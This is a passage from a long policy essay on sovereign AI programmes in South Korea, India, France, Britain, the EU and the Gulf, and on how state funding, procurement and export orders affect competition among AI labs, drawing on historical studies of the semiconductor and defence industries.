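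Officials also announced that the gap between the best Korean model and the best in the world had narrowed from 19 points to 16 since January. They based this on Motif's score of 47. The best team still in the contest was 26 points behind, which was wider than the January gap. A team would have needed about 60 points to reach 95% of the world leader's score.

A general index can mislead, and some people suspected that teams had tuned their models to the tests. The ministry asked Artificial Analysis about this, and it found no sign of systematic memorisation, according to 안 (2026), in *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억*. Motif objected to the decision and asked for the detailed scores, but it was not among the three teams still competing in October. Choosing the more usable models makes sense for putting AI into Korean offices and factories, but it does not fit the ministry's announced aim of coming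 close to the world's best.

The support is modest. The ministry raised it from about 768 Nvidia B200 chips in the first half of 2026 to about 1,000 in the second. An official valued six months' use at about 40 billion won ($30 million) per team.

### A second Korean programme

Ryu has more or less admitted that this is not enough. He told reporters that models had improved much faster since Anthropic announced Mythos in April and that the gap had widened. In May and June the ministry consulted about ten experts from major AI companies, who reportedly agreed that the country needed investment on a completely different scale.

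The result is a separate frontier programme, due to start in March 2027 with 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) of state money. This time the state will buy shares, and the companies must match its investment. *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (Nam, 2026) reports that 3.9 trillion won is for 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips and 800 billion is for training data. The chip budget works out at about $290,000 a chip, so it presumably also covers servers, networks and buildings. The ministry will choose a lead developer by tender, perhaps in February, according to The Standard's *South Korea plans to develop US$3.5 billion frontier AI model*.

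The target has also changed, from 95% of the best American model's performance to competing with the leading Chinese open models, which is more realistic. Parliament passed the 2027 budget on 2 December. It gives the ministry 4.6 trillion won for chips, data and talent, according to The Korea Times' *Science ministry's budget set at $22.5 bil. next year* (2026). The article's breakdown has no separate figure for the frontier programme.

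### India's cheap chips for Sarvam

India's government subsidizes computing for about 20 start-ups through the IndiaAI Mission, which has a budget of 10,372 crore rupees (a little over $1 billion). The start-ups can rent chips at a discount of up to 40%, and the government pays the subsidy to the cloud companies that own the chips. Sarvam, the start-up that has received the most attention, was allocated 4,096 Nvidia H100 chips, according to Hindustan Times' *Should the government own a piece of AI companies?*.

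The government may also get shares in Sarvam. Officials have considered turning the support into a stake of 1 to 2% through convertible instruments, which are loans or similar claims that become shares later. Raj, in *What Centre's proposed stake in Sarvam means for India's AI ambitions*, attributes this account to a report in The Economic Times. Published accounts still describe the stake as a proposal. It would be worth $15 million to $30 million at Sarvam's June valuation. A stake that small would give the state a little of the profit and almost no influence, much like the 5% stake that OpenAI has reportedly discussed giving Washington.

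Sarvam used the cheap chips to train a model with 105 billion parameters from scratch, and published the weights in February 2026. It released an improved version on 22 November. In one user's comparison, the new version matched Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, a small, cheap model, but Free Press Journal's *India’s Sarvam AI Launches Upgraded 105B Model* notes that nobody outside the company has checked the figures. There is little other outside evidence, though in August the research organisation Epoch AI's list of notable models for 2026 included only American, Chinese and Korean ones. This evidence suggests that Sarvam is not near the frontier, and the company compares the model with lightweight rivals.

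Sarvam plans to build a larger model, with a trillion parameters, and to spend $150 million to $200 million on its data, computing and research. It first promised the model within six months of July, and later gave February as the date. February looks optimistic, because co-founder Pratyush Kumar said in October that the company was still setting up the chips and that training would take three to four months after that, according to Mint's *Sarvam’s trillion-parameter model to cost $150-200 million, says co-founder Pratyush Kumar*.

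### France's agreement with Mistral

France's armed forces ministry pays to use Mistral's models and leaves the training to the company. The two signed a three-year framework agreement on 16 December 2025, and the ministry has not disclosed the sum, according to The Insider's *Минобороны Франции заключило трехлетний контракт с ИИ-стартапом Mistral AI*. The agreement gives the armed forces, the Atomic Energy Commission, the aerospace research office and the navy's hydrographic service access to Mistral's models, software and engineers. Likely uses include translation, transcription and document analysis.

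The French armed forces ministry's main gain from its agreement with Mistral is control over where the models run. Mistral will fine-tune them on defence data and install them on French infrastructure, according to CNA's *France's armed forces ministry awards Mistral AI framework agreement*. The ministry does not depend on Mistral alone. LeMagIT's *Le ministère des Armées officialise son accord-cadre avec Mistral AI* describes a chat and translation platform that the ministry built itself on open-weight models, which its staff replace regularly. The platform passed 100,000 users at the end of 2025.

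Public money also reaches Mistral through investment funds. Bpifrance, the French state investment bank, joined its funding round in September 2025. A year later Mistral raised €3 billion at a valuation of just over €21 billion. One of the three lead investors was the Scaleup Europe Fund, whose anchor investor is the European Commission, according to Realtid's *Miljardregn över europeiska AI-jätten när svenska EQT kliver in*. Another was South Korea's Samsung. In *Mistral AI est-elle encore une entreprise française ?*, Boero (2026) also finds American and Gulf investors among the owners and asks how far the company still controls its own capital. Foreign ownership matters less to the army than it seems, because a shareholder can't remotely switch off a model on a French military server.

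Mistral is well behind the leading labs. In August the Korean ministry reported that all four of its teams were ahead of the main European and Canadian models. The lowest of the four scored 31 on the Artificial Analysis index, while the best model in the world scored 63. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, says the new money will buy about as much compute as the Chinese labs have. Laurence reports in *Mistral AI lève 3 milliards d'euros (et accueille Samsung à son capital)* that some observers think Mistral is moving away from the race, because it now also builds data centres and tailors AI for companies. Mistral denies this.

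### Britain and the European Union

Britain set up a Sovereign AI Unit in 2025 with up to £500 million. It can invest in British AI companies and help them get computing power, so the state may come to own shares in several of them. The unit does not aim to build a single national general-purpose model, so it has no model to compare with Claude or GPT on an index. Britain is home to a frontier lab, Google DeepMind, but an American company owns it.

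The European Union's main plan is to build AI gigafactories, data centres with around 100,000 advanced chips each. In February 2025 the European Commission proposed a €20 billion fund for them, to be combined with private money. In exchange for public support, European companies and researchers would get computing time. The plan would not itself produce a model, but it could give a lab such as Mistral far more computing power than the 3,000 Nvidia chips it used to train Mistral Large 3 in 2025.

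### The Gulf: shares in other countries' labs

The United Arab Emirates has invested in leading American labs through MGX, an Abu Dhabi firm that the AI company G42 and the state fund Mubadala launched in 2024. MGX owns shares in Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, and its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is the country's national security adviser. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund has invested in Anthropic and xAI, and the Saudi state-backed company Humain has invested in xAI, according to Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic at first refused money from the region on moral and national security grounds, but later changed its mind.

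MGX was one of the lead investors in Anthropic's $30 billion round in February 2026 and OpenAI's $122 billion round in March, and it took part in Anthropic's $65 billion round in May. These amounts are totals from all investors. MGX has since closed a $49 billion fund that includes other investors' money, according to NDTV's *OpenAI, Anthropic Backer Raises $49 Billion AI Fund*.

Varghese, in *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain*, puts MGX's profit on Anthropic after the November share sale at $20 billion, more than five times what South Korea plans to spend on its frontier programme. MGX's investments also give the UAE part-ownership of labs that really are at the frontier.

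Investing in Anthropic has not given the UAE a secure supply of American models. MGX already owned shares in the company on 12 June, and the Commerce Department's order made no exception for investors. Investors may get attention from managers and goodwill in Washington, but the US government decides who may use an American model.

### What each programme buys

| Programme | What the state gives | What the state gets | Independent result in 2026 |
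|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea, contest | Chips worth about $30 million per team for six months | Models trained from scratch by Korean teams | Best remaining team 37, Motif 47, world's best 63 (August) |
| South Korea, frontier programme | $3.5 billion, if the plan holds | Shares | No model yet |
| India, Sarvam | Discount on 4,096 chips | Published weights, perhaps 1–2% of the company | None, company tests only |
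| France, Mistral | Three-year agreement, sum undisclosed | Use of models on French infrastructure | Main European models below 31 (August) |
| UAE, MGX | Share purchases in three US labs | Part of the profits | Labs at the frontier |

### Secure supply, and the free alternative

The best argument for a national lab is that its model keeps working whatever the US government decides, because a copy on servers in Seoul or Paris needs no licence from the Commerce Department.

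But the same is true of any open-weight model, including those from foreign labs. France's armed forces already rely on such models for office work. On 16 November, Sarvam launched Token Factory, a commercial service that runs models by DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu and Google on chips in India. Critics complained that a company with public support was selling access to Chinese models. According to *Sarvam hosting China AI models doesn't violate India AI Mission* (Aryan, 2026), S. Krishnan, the senior civil servant at India's technology ministry, replied that hosting them broke no rule and that the government itself used some of these services.

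A country with its own lab would still get new models if Moonshot or DeepSeek stopped publishing their weights, which could happen next year. Its defence ministry may also distrust a Chinese model if it can't find out how the model was trained. And a country that has trained a model has people who know how to change one. These are good reasons to keep a competent team at work, but the team doesn't need to reach the frontier. By the same reasoning, South Korea's ban on fine-tuning foreign models looks expensive, because a Korean team can keep and run a fine-tuned model just as safely as one it trained from scratch. The ban's benefit is that it preserves the skill of training models.

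### Local languages

American labs have less reason than an Indian lab to care about Hindi or Tamil. Sarvam's founders point out that only about 1% of the training data for the big models was in Indian languages. Many Indians switch between English, Hindi and another language within one conversation, or write Indian words in the Roman alphabet. General models handle this less accurately and at higher cost. There seems to be real demand for something better, since Sarvam says its voice products now handle 750 million minutes of speech a year.

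Amit Ranjan, who co-founded India's DigiLocker document service, doubts that this is enough. He told the Hindustan Times that people choose an email service because it works, whatever country it comes from, and will judge AI the same way. He is probably right about consumers. But government offices and banks that need to keep data in India have a reason to choose a local supplier, and an Indian model that is slightly worse in English may still be better for a farmer who phones a helpline in their own language. Serving local languages is a good reason to fund a lab, and it costs relatively little because it depends more on data than on enormous amounts of compute.

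### Sums too small to reach the frontier

By June 2026 Anthropic was spending at least $1.25 billion a month on compute, according to Semafor. South Korea's $3.5 billion would cover less than three months of that, and Sarvam's trillion-parameter model would cost less than Anthropic spends on compute in five days. The Korean plan's 10,000 chips are a tenth of the number in Solstice, the US Energy Department's planned supercomputer. Harish Mehta, a founder of India's software industry association, concludes that India has already lost the race to build large language models.

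Supporters can answer that following costs less than leading. Motif came within 16 points of the world's best model with a small research staff, and China's Moonshot got closer with far less money than the American labs have. South Korea's new target, the best Chinese open models, fits this reasoning.

The answer works for general office tasks, where a year-old model is still useful, but it works badly for the threat Ryu mentioned. If an attacker has a model like Mythos, a defender with a much weaker model may not find the flaws in time. For cyber defence, a middle-sized country would gain more from guaranteed access to the best foreign model than from owning a mediocre one.

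Mehta has another objection, which more funding would not resolve. Unlike a road, a model goes out of date soon after the government has paid for it, and the researchers who could improve it may leave for another company.

### Dependence on American chips

These programmes all run on Nvidia hardware, with B200 and Vera Rubin chips in South Korea, H100s in India and H200s at Mistral. The US government controls exports of such chips, so a country that trains its own model to escape American control still needs American permission to buy them.

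Relying on foreign chips, however, leaves a country less exposed than relying on foreign models. The Commerce Department can cut off a model in an evening, but chips that have already arrived keep working for years, so a country with a stock of them has time to find another supplier or negotiate. Upstage has begun working with the Korean chip designer FuriosaAI, which is one reason experts rated Upstage well in August. South Korea also has some leverage that India and France lack, because Samsung makes memory that AI data centres can't do without.

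### Duplicated effort

South Korea first divided its support among five teams and has now added a second programme with an overlapping aim. Lee (2026), in *[COVER STORY] Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*, reports that it is unclear how the ministry will divide the work between the two. Ryu says the contest will concentrate on industrial uses and the new programme on the frontier. India also funds two efforts, since BharatGen, a government-funded consortium under the technology institute IIT Bombay, is building a trillion-parameter model too.

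Some duplication is useful because nobody knows in advance which team will do best. Motif joined the Korean contest late, as a replacement, and got the highest test score. But a contest only helps if the organisers keep the winners, and each round takes chips away from a team that has just learned to use them. The ministry could have dropped fewer teams or scored them on its one stated goal.

Duplication between countries may be more wasteful than duplication within them. Several governments are paying separately for models that will do much the same job a year or two behind the leaders. The Scaleup Europe Fund is one way to share the cost, and companies already invest in other countries' leading labs, as Samsung has in Mistral.

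Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan, in *India Wants AI Champions, Where Is Its AI Industry?*, object to champions altogether and would judge India by the depth of its whole AI industry rather than the number of companies the government picks. Jaspreet Bindra, who runs the consultancy AI & Beyond, told Raj that state shareholdings should be "the exception, not the model". Shared computing and public datasets are a safer use of a small budget because they would help both the winners and the losers of any contest.

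### Bargaining power

A government that could manage without an American lab is in a stronger position to ask that lab for better terms, such as servers on its own soil or a promise of notice before access is cut off. This is a reasonable justification for paying for a second-best model, even if the government never uses it.

This reason is also the least tested. No American lab has yet made a public concession because of these programmes, and the labs cannot promise much, because the June order came from their government. Only Washington could guarantee access, perhaps in a trade or defence agreement. In such a negotiation, South Korea could offer memory chips and the Gulf states could offer capital. Sarvam's 105-billion-parameter model would be a much weaker offer than either.

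## What state money and control do to competition among AI labs

South Korea dropped the team with the highest test score from its national contest, and the US government made Anthropic switch off its two best models while competitors kept selling theirs. Decisions like these affect which labs gain customers, money and time. The table compares the eight cases. Many of the losses are missed opportunities, so they are harder to measure than the payments.

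| Case | What the state gave | What it got | Who gained | Who lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos | No money | Briefings on what the model could do | About 200 organisations with early access | Organisations outside the programme |
| Pentagon contracts | About $2 million each to OpenAI, Google and Anthropic at signing | Adapted models, engineers' time, forecasts | The eight suppliers of May 2026 | Labs outside that group |
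| Dispute with Anthropic | No money, only orders | Suppliers that accept any lawful use | OpenAI, SpaceX and other replacements | Anthropic, and contractors that relied on Claude |
| Orders on model access | No money | Early access to models, compute for tests | Probably competitors, for a few weeks | Anthropic, OpenAI and their customers |
| Public shareholdings | $5.7 billion to Intel at closing | Up to 9.9% of Intel | Intel | Perhaps other chipmakers, but no lab so far |
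| Genesis Mission | More than $5 billion in commitments, and federal land | A research platform, $2.5 billion of help from companies | National laboratories and their suppliers | No clear loser |
| China's state funds | About 29.5 billion yuan to DeepSeek, other sums elsewhere | Just under 5% of DeepSeek | DeepSeek, Moonshot | American investors |
| Sovereign AI | Chips, subsidies, contracts, share purchases | Models on home soil, or profits for the UAE | Sarvam, Mistral, three Korean teams | Motif and Naver Cloud |

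### What the cases have in common

No state paid most of the cost of training a frontier model in any of these cases. Government contracts bring in less than 1% of Anthropic's revenue, according to the prospectus for its share sale, as reported in Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*. Even at DeepSeek, private investors supplied most of the money in both funding rounds.

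Government orders affected the labs more than government money did. AlgeriaTech, a news site, put Anthropic's annualized revenue at $47 billion in May 2026, up from $9 billion at the end of 2025. The Commerce Department's controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 lasted 18 days, a period in which Anthropic would normally take in about $2.3 billion at that rate. The controls must have cost it much less than that, because its older models stayed on sale. But even a tenth of $2.3 billion would be more than 100 times what the Pentagon committed to Anthropic when it signed the 2025 agreement.

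These states' policies differ mainly because only the United States and China have leading labs. Those two can restrict who uses or finances their labs, while South Korea, India and France subsidise the labs they have. The governments also differ in how openly they choose among labs. South Korea announced how it would score its teams, and Motif could object when it lost. The Pentagon has not publicly explained why it picked Reflection AI over other young companies.

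### Guaranteed demand

A government that promises to buy a product can persuade companies to develop it before anyone else wants it. The best-known example is the integrated circuit, which puts many transistors on one chip and first went on sale in 1961. The cases do not show such promises having this effect in frontier AI, where private customers came first.

The government's share of American sales comes from Mowery (2011), *Federal Policy and the Development of Semiconductors, Computer Hardware, and Computer Software*. The last column is that share multiplied by total sales.

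| Year | Total US sales | Government share | Government purchases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | $4 million | 100% | $4 million |
| 1965 | $79 million | 55% | $43 million |
| 1969 | $413 million | 36% | $149 million |
| 1974 | $1,204 million | 20% | $241 million |
| 1978 | $2,080 million | 10% | $208 million |

Estimates for the early years vary, and another series puts the 1965 share at 72%. In both series, the government began as the main buyer and became a minor one within about 15 years, even though its purchases grew many times over.

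According to Mowery, Texas Instruments developed its integrated circuit largely with its own money, and the prospect of military contracts acted much like a prize. Large orders then gave manufacturers practice, and each doubling of the total number of early semiconductors produced cut the cost of making them by 20 to 30%. The lower prices created a commercial market. The military also helped new firms to enter by buying from companies with little or no record of supplying it. In 1959 new firms received only 22% of federal research contracts in semiconductors but made 63% of the industry's sales.

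The military also required a "second source" for each part, a competing company able to make an identical one. To comply, firms exchanged designs and manufacturing know-how with competitors, which spread the technology across the industry. Trump's June 2026 memorandum is also meant to avoid dependence on one vendor, but it does this by having the government buy several different models. That spreads contracts among labs but not technical knowledge, because OpenAI does not have to teach Google how to build GPT.

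The Pentagon's chip purchases in the 1960s are a poor guide to AI. The labs already have more demand than the Pentagon could guarantee. Chips also get cheaper as a factory makes more of them, but a lab trains a model once, so military orders for more copies don't make the next model cheaper to train.

AI today looks more like the chip industry of the 1980s, when commercial buyers dominated. In 1980 the Pentagon began a programme to develop very fast chips for weapons. It planned to spend a little over $200 million over six years but spent nearly $900 million over ten. Mowery concludes that the programme missed its objectives and showed how little influence the government had left in a mostly commercial market. The Pentagon's purchases probably give it no more influence over AI labs today.

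### Cheaper capital

State backing can also make it easier to raise private money, though Intel is the only case that may show this. For the AI labs this is mostly a prediction, and the best evidence comes from smaller firms.

In *Opening up Military Innovation* (2024), Howell, Rathje and colleagues studied US Air Force research awards to small businesses. In a conventional contest, the Air Force asks for something specific, such as a replacement for the silver paint on aircraft. From 2018 it also held open contests, in which firms could propose any technology they thought it might need. Three evaluators scored each proposal, and the ranking decided who won. Howell and colleagues compared firms just above the cutoff with firms just below it, because the two groups should be alike in most other ways. Their main sample was 2,283 firms that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had never won such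 an award.

Winning an open contest raised a firm's chance of a later defence contract outside the programme by 11.4 percentage points, and its chance of getting venture capital by 12 points. The effect on venture capital is very large, because only about 7% of firms in the sample got any. Winning a conventional contest had no positive effect on either, but it did raise the chance of winning another award from the same programme. Anduril, a weapons start-up, received its first government contract through an open contest in 2019 and won at least $756 million more by 2023.

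Howell and colleagues suggest that an open award lets a start-up show investors that a large customer is interested. This could help a young AI company, but it matters much less to a lab whose products investors already know. The programme also funds no classified work, so the results are weak evidence about agreements whose terms are secret. The clearest lesson for AI is that governments learn more as buyers when they let suppliers suggest uses officials haven't thought of. The 2025 agreements, under which labs advise officials on AI strategy and on what future models may do, leave some room for such suggestions.

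Defence research money also seems to attract private research money in larger industries. In *The Intellectual Spoils of War*, Moretti, Steinwender and van Reenen (2025) compared industries across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and followed individual French firms. Because governments may fund industries that are already growing, they used changes in predicted defence research spending, which should depend less on an industry's commercial prospects. A 10% increase in government-funded research raised privately funded research by roughly 5%, which suggests that public money doesn't merely replace private money. But a percentage effect can't tell us much about frontier AI, where the government's share of research funding starts close to zero.

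In an older and more dramatic estimate, Robert Noyce wrote in *Integrated circuits in military equipment* that an initial $2 million from the government had led to about $100 million of research spending on integrated circuits. Noyce ran the semiconductor division of Fairchild, which sold such circuits, so he had a reason to praise the arrangement. The Pentagon also committed about $2 million to each of three AI labs in 2025, a sum worth far less after decades of inflation. The labs had already spent billions by then, so the Pentagon's money did not prompt that investment.

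Anthropic's experience suggests that a leading lab can also raise money against the government's wishes. Its record share sale in November went ahead while the Pentagon still called the company a supply-chain risk, though being out of favour may have lowered the price of the shares.

### Clearances, secure sites and the number of suppliers

To do secret work, a supplier needs vetted staff, secure buildings and a way to run its product on closed networks, and these cost about the same however much it sells. For example, vetting Anthropic took 18 months, and the labs depend on a few cloud companies for secure data centres.

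People expect such costs to reduce the number of suppliers, because a large lab can spread them over more income than a start-up can. They often cite the American arms industry as a warning. According to the Department of Defense's *State of Competition within the Defense Industrial Base* (2022), the number of aerospace and defence prime contractors, which deal directly with the government on large programmes, fell from 51 to 5 during the 1990s. Between 1990 and 2020, the number of tactical missile makers fell from 13 to 3, and the number of satellite makers from 8 to 4.

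The main cause of the mergers was falling demand. The end of the Cold War left too few large programmes for 51 companies, and Defense Secretary Les Aspin encouraged them to merge, according to AFCEA, an association for people who work on military communications. The Pentagon's report cites a finding that mergers averaged $10 to $11 billion a year while defence budgets fell, compared with $4.5 billion in the nine years of budget growth after the 11 September 2001 attacks. A company that lost one contract might wait years to compete for the next, and many couldn't afford to keep their engineers that long.

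Frontier labs are in a different position. Defence spending on AI is rising, and a lab that loses a Pentagon contract can still sell to banks and software companies, as Anthropic does. Training costs so much that only a few labs would lead even if the Pentagon bought nothing. The comparison better fits small companies that build AI only for the military, since they have no other customers.

The arms industry also shows the risks to a government buyer when the number of suppliers falls. Studies had found no strong link between consolidation and higher prices for weapons programmes, but the Pentagon worried about weaker incentives to innovate and gaps in supply. It also reported that some contractors had used their rights over data and designs to keep the government from switching to a competitor. An AI lab that keeps its model weights has similar leverage over a customer that has built its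 work around one model, though the Pentagon moved about 90% of its classified AI work off Claude in roughly half a year.

### Reflection AI and Nvidia in, Anthropic out

In these cases, state control most clearly affects which companies may sell to the military. In May 2026 the Pentagon accepted Reflection AI, which had not yet released a model, and Nvidia, known mainly for its chips. It excluded Anthropic, whose Claude it was already using in classified work. Quality can't explain the choice. Anthropic wouldn't accept unlimited lawful use, while both newcomers offered open models. TechSpot quotes Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, as saying that open models make systems safer, though Nvidia also sells chips to people who run them.

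The Pentagon was probably right to bring in suppliers of open models, because it can run and alter those models itself, which solves much of the problem it had with Anthropic. The choice of Reflection AI is harder to judge. Nvidia is one of the start-up's investors, and Reflection was reportedly seeking money at a valuation of $25 billion around the time of the agreement. The effect that Howell and colleagues measured suggests that a Pentagon contract would help it raise that money. But there was no published ranking of candidates, so Reflection can't be compared with companies that narrowly missed out.

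Exclusion did Anthropic less harm than many people expected. In June, three months after the designation, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) placed it ahead of OpenAI and SpaceX, mainly because it had concentrated early on business customers. Its government revenue was too small for losing it to determine the company's position. Exclusion would hurt other companies more. Mint contrasts Anthropic with SpaceX, whose filing warned that worse relations with US agencies could materially harm its business.

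The indirect damage is less certain. Anthropic warned investors that the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however the lawsuits end, and that customers might delay or abandon purchases or demand extra contractual protection (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*). Companies list possible harms in a prospectus because investors may sue over undisclosed risks. Anthropic told a court that one partner had already switched to a competing model for part of its work, but Anthropic's revenue has grown very quickly. The exclusion therefore moved some sales to competitors without changing which labs lead.

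### Delayed releases

The US government held back GPT-5.6 for 13 days and kept Fable 5 off the market for 18. Because the lead among labs changes with almost every release, even delays this short can decide which model a company tries first. A delay imposed on only one lab gives the others time to sell without competition from its new model, while a delay imposed on every lab would leave their ranking much the same.

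David Linthicum, a cloud-computing analyst, predicted in June that such orders would have a "chilling effect" on research and that OpenAI might think twice before releasing its next model, according to Fortune (2026). The prediction about releases looks wrong so far, since OpenAI put GPT-5.6 on sale the following month and had reached GPT-6.2 by November. Linthicum also expected the government and Anthropic to settle within 48 hours, but they took two more weeks. An effect on research would be harder to see from outside, because labs don't announce projects they decide not to start.

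In June 1948 Bell Labs showed its new transistor privately to military researchers, partly to find out whether they would insist on classifying it. They did not, and Bell Labs later held meetings, with the military's encouragement, to teach other companies the technology. Mowery counts this openness among the reasons the American chip industry grew so fast. Classifying the transistor would have kept it from rivals for a time, but it would also have delayed the commercial industry that later supplied the military's best chips.

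### Lost foreign customers

Linthicum also expected foreign customers to gradually switch to models from their own countries. Investors in these cases have acted on this idea, but there is no good measure of how many customers have switched. Sarvam and Mistral both raised money in the months after the June order, but they would have sought it anyway, and neither has a model that could replace Fable 5 for demanding work.

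Anthropic warned investors that the government could impose similar restrictions again. A foreign bank would probably be sensible to keep using the best American model and have a second one ready, perhaps an open-weight model on its own servers. American labs would then lose some sales but keep most of them. Signing up with OpenAI in June would not have protected a bank, since the government restricted OpenAI's next model before the month was over. American labs as a group would therefore lose business to whichever lab offers the best model outside American control. That is currently a Chinese lab, even though the restrictions were meant to protect American security.

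### Separate versions for the government and the public

Labs already sell different versions of their models to different customers, as Anthropic does with Claude Gov, Mythos and Fable. A security company that gets Mythos can find flaws that a competitor using Fable may miss, so deciding who gets access also affects competition among the labs' customers.

The history of chips suggests that the government's AI models may fall behind commercial ones. Mowery writes that by the 1970s, chips built to military specifications often performed worse than commercial chips, although they could withstand more heat and vibration. Slow procurement was one cause. Claude Gov doesn't need a separate industry because it comes from the same line of models that Anthropic sells to everyone. But the Pentagon tests each new version before installing it, and if testing takes months, soldiers will use an older model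 than the public does.

Government work can also improve a company's commercial products. *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman, 2022) examines this among Chinese facial recognition firms. It identifies 7,837 firms and 28,023 contracts between such firms and public security agencies, including the police. The agencies own huge quantities of street video, which a firm can use to train its software once it has a contract.

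A firm that wins a police contract may gain money, reputation and connections as well as data, so Beraja and colleagues compared two kinds of contract to isolate the effect of the data. They called a contract data-rich if the local area had more surveillance cameras per person than the median, and data-scarce if it had fewer. Comparing each firm's output before and after its first contract, they found that firms with data-rich contracts produced about two more commercial software products over three years than firms with data-scarce ones. Firms with data-rich contracts also produced more government software, so the public work did not crowd out the private work. The two groups had been developing at a similar pace before the contracts, which makes it more likely that the data caused the difference.

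The result depends on data that private firms can't easily get but that also has commercial uses, as when an algorithm trained on police video can also recognise shoppers. The Pentagon's agreements also offer labs test data, but a lab can't safely train a public model on secret material, because users might be able to extract it. A lab could still use what it learns about running agents on difficult networks to improve its commercial products. The benefit is likely to be larger in fields such as satellite images, where the state holds much of the best data.

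In a 2021 version of the paper, Beraja and colleagues also warned that demand from a surveillance state can distort innovation, take resources from other uses and violate civil liberties. Because their measure counts products and doesn't capture any of these costs, a rise in commercial software doesn't prove that a country gained overall from such contracts.

### Whether security rules protect incumbents

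Many opponents of new rules for frontier models argue that the rules would benefit the leading labs, mainly because of fixed costs. An outside auditor, a board committee and a team to deal with officials cost a small lab nearly as much as a large one.

The events of 2026 only partly support this argument, because the rules have so far burdened the incumbents more than they have protected them. The government's harshest measures fell on Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the largest labs, while smaller American developers faced no order of this kind. The voluntary review also excludes open-weight models. A closed lab that takes part may have to wait up to 30 days before giving a new model even to its trusted partners, but the developer of an equally capable open-weight model can publish it as soon as it is ready.

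Open-weight developers have more reason to fear the rules that may come next. They couldn't obey an order like the one of 12 June, because they can't check the nationality of everyone who downloads a file. They also can't switch off a model after releasing it, the way Anthropic did. If a law required approval before release, officials would probably refuse open-weight models more often, because they couldn't undo a mistake. American developers would then lose business to Chinese ones, whose models anyone outside the United States could still download.

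Supporters of strict rules point out that Kimi K3's safeguards failed in the July tests, and that nobody can add a filter to copies people already have. If an open-weight model reached the level of capability at which Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview, its developer would put everyone who runs unpatched software at risk by releasing it. Supporters argue that the rules would burden that developer more than a closed lab because the danger would be harder to undo, not to protect incumbents.

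The effect on competition depends largely on where a law draws the line. If its duties began only above a measured level of ability, most small and open-weight developers would never face them, and the costs would fall on companies that can pay. If the line stayed secret, as it is under Trump's order, a start-up would have to spend its investors' money on a model without knowing whether it would be allowed to publish it. That would also hurt the Pentagon, which chose Nvidia and Reflection AI partly to have American open models of its own.
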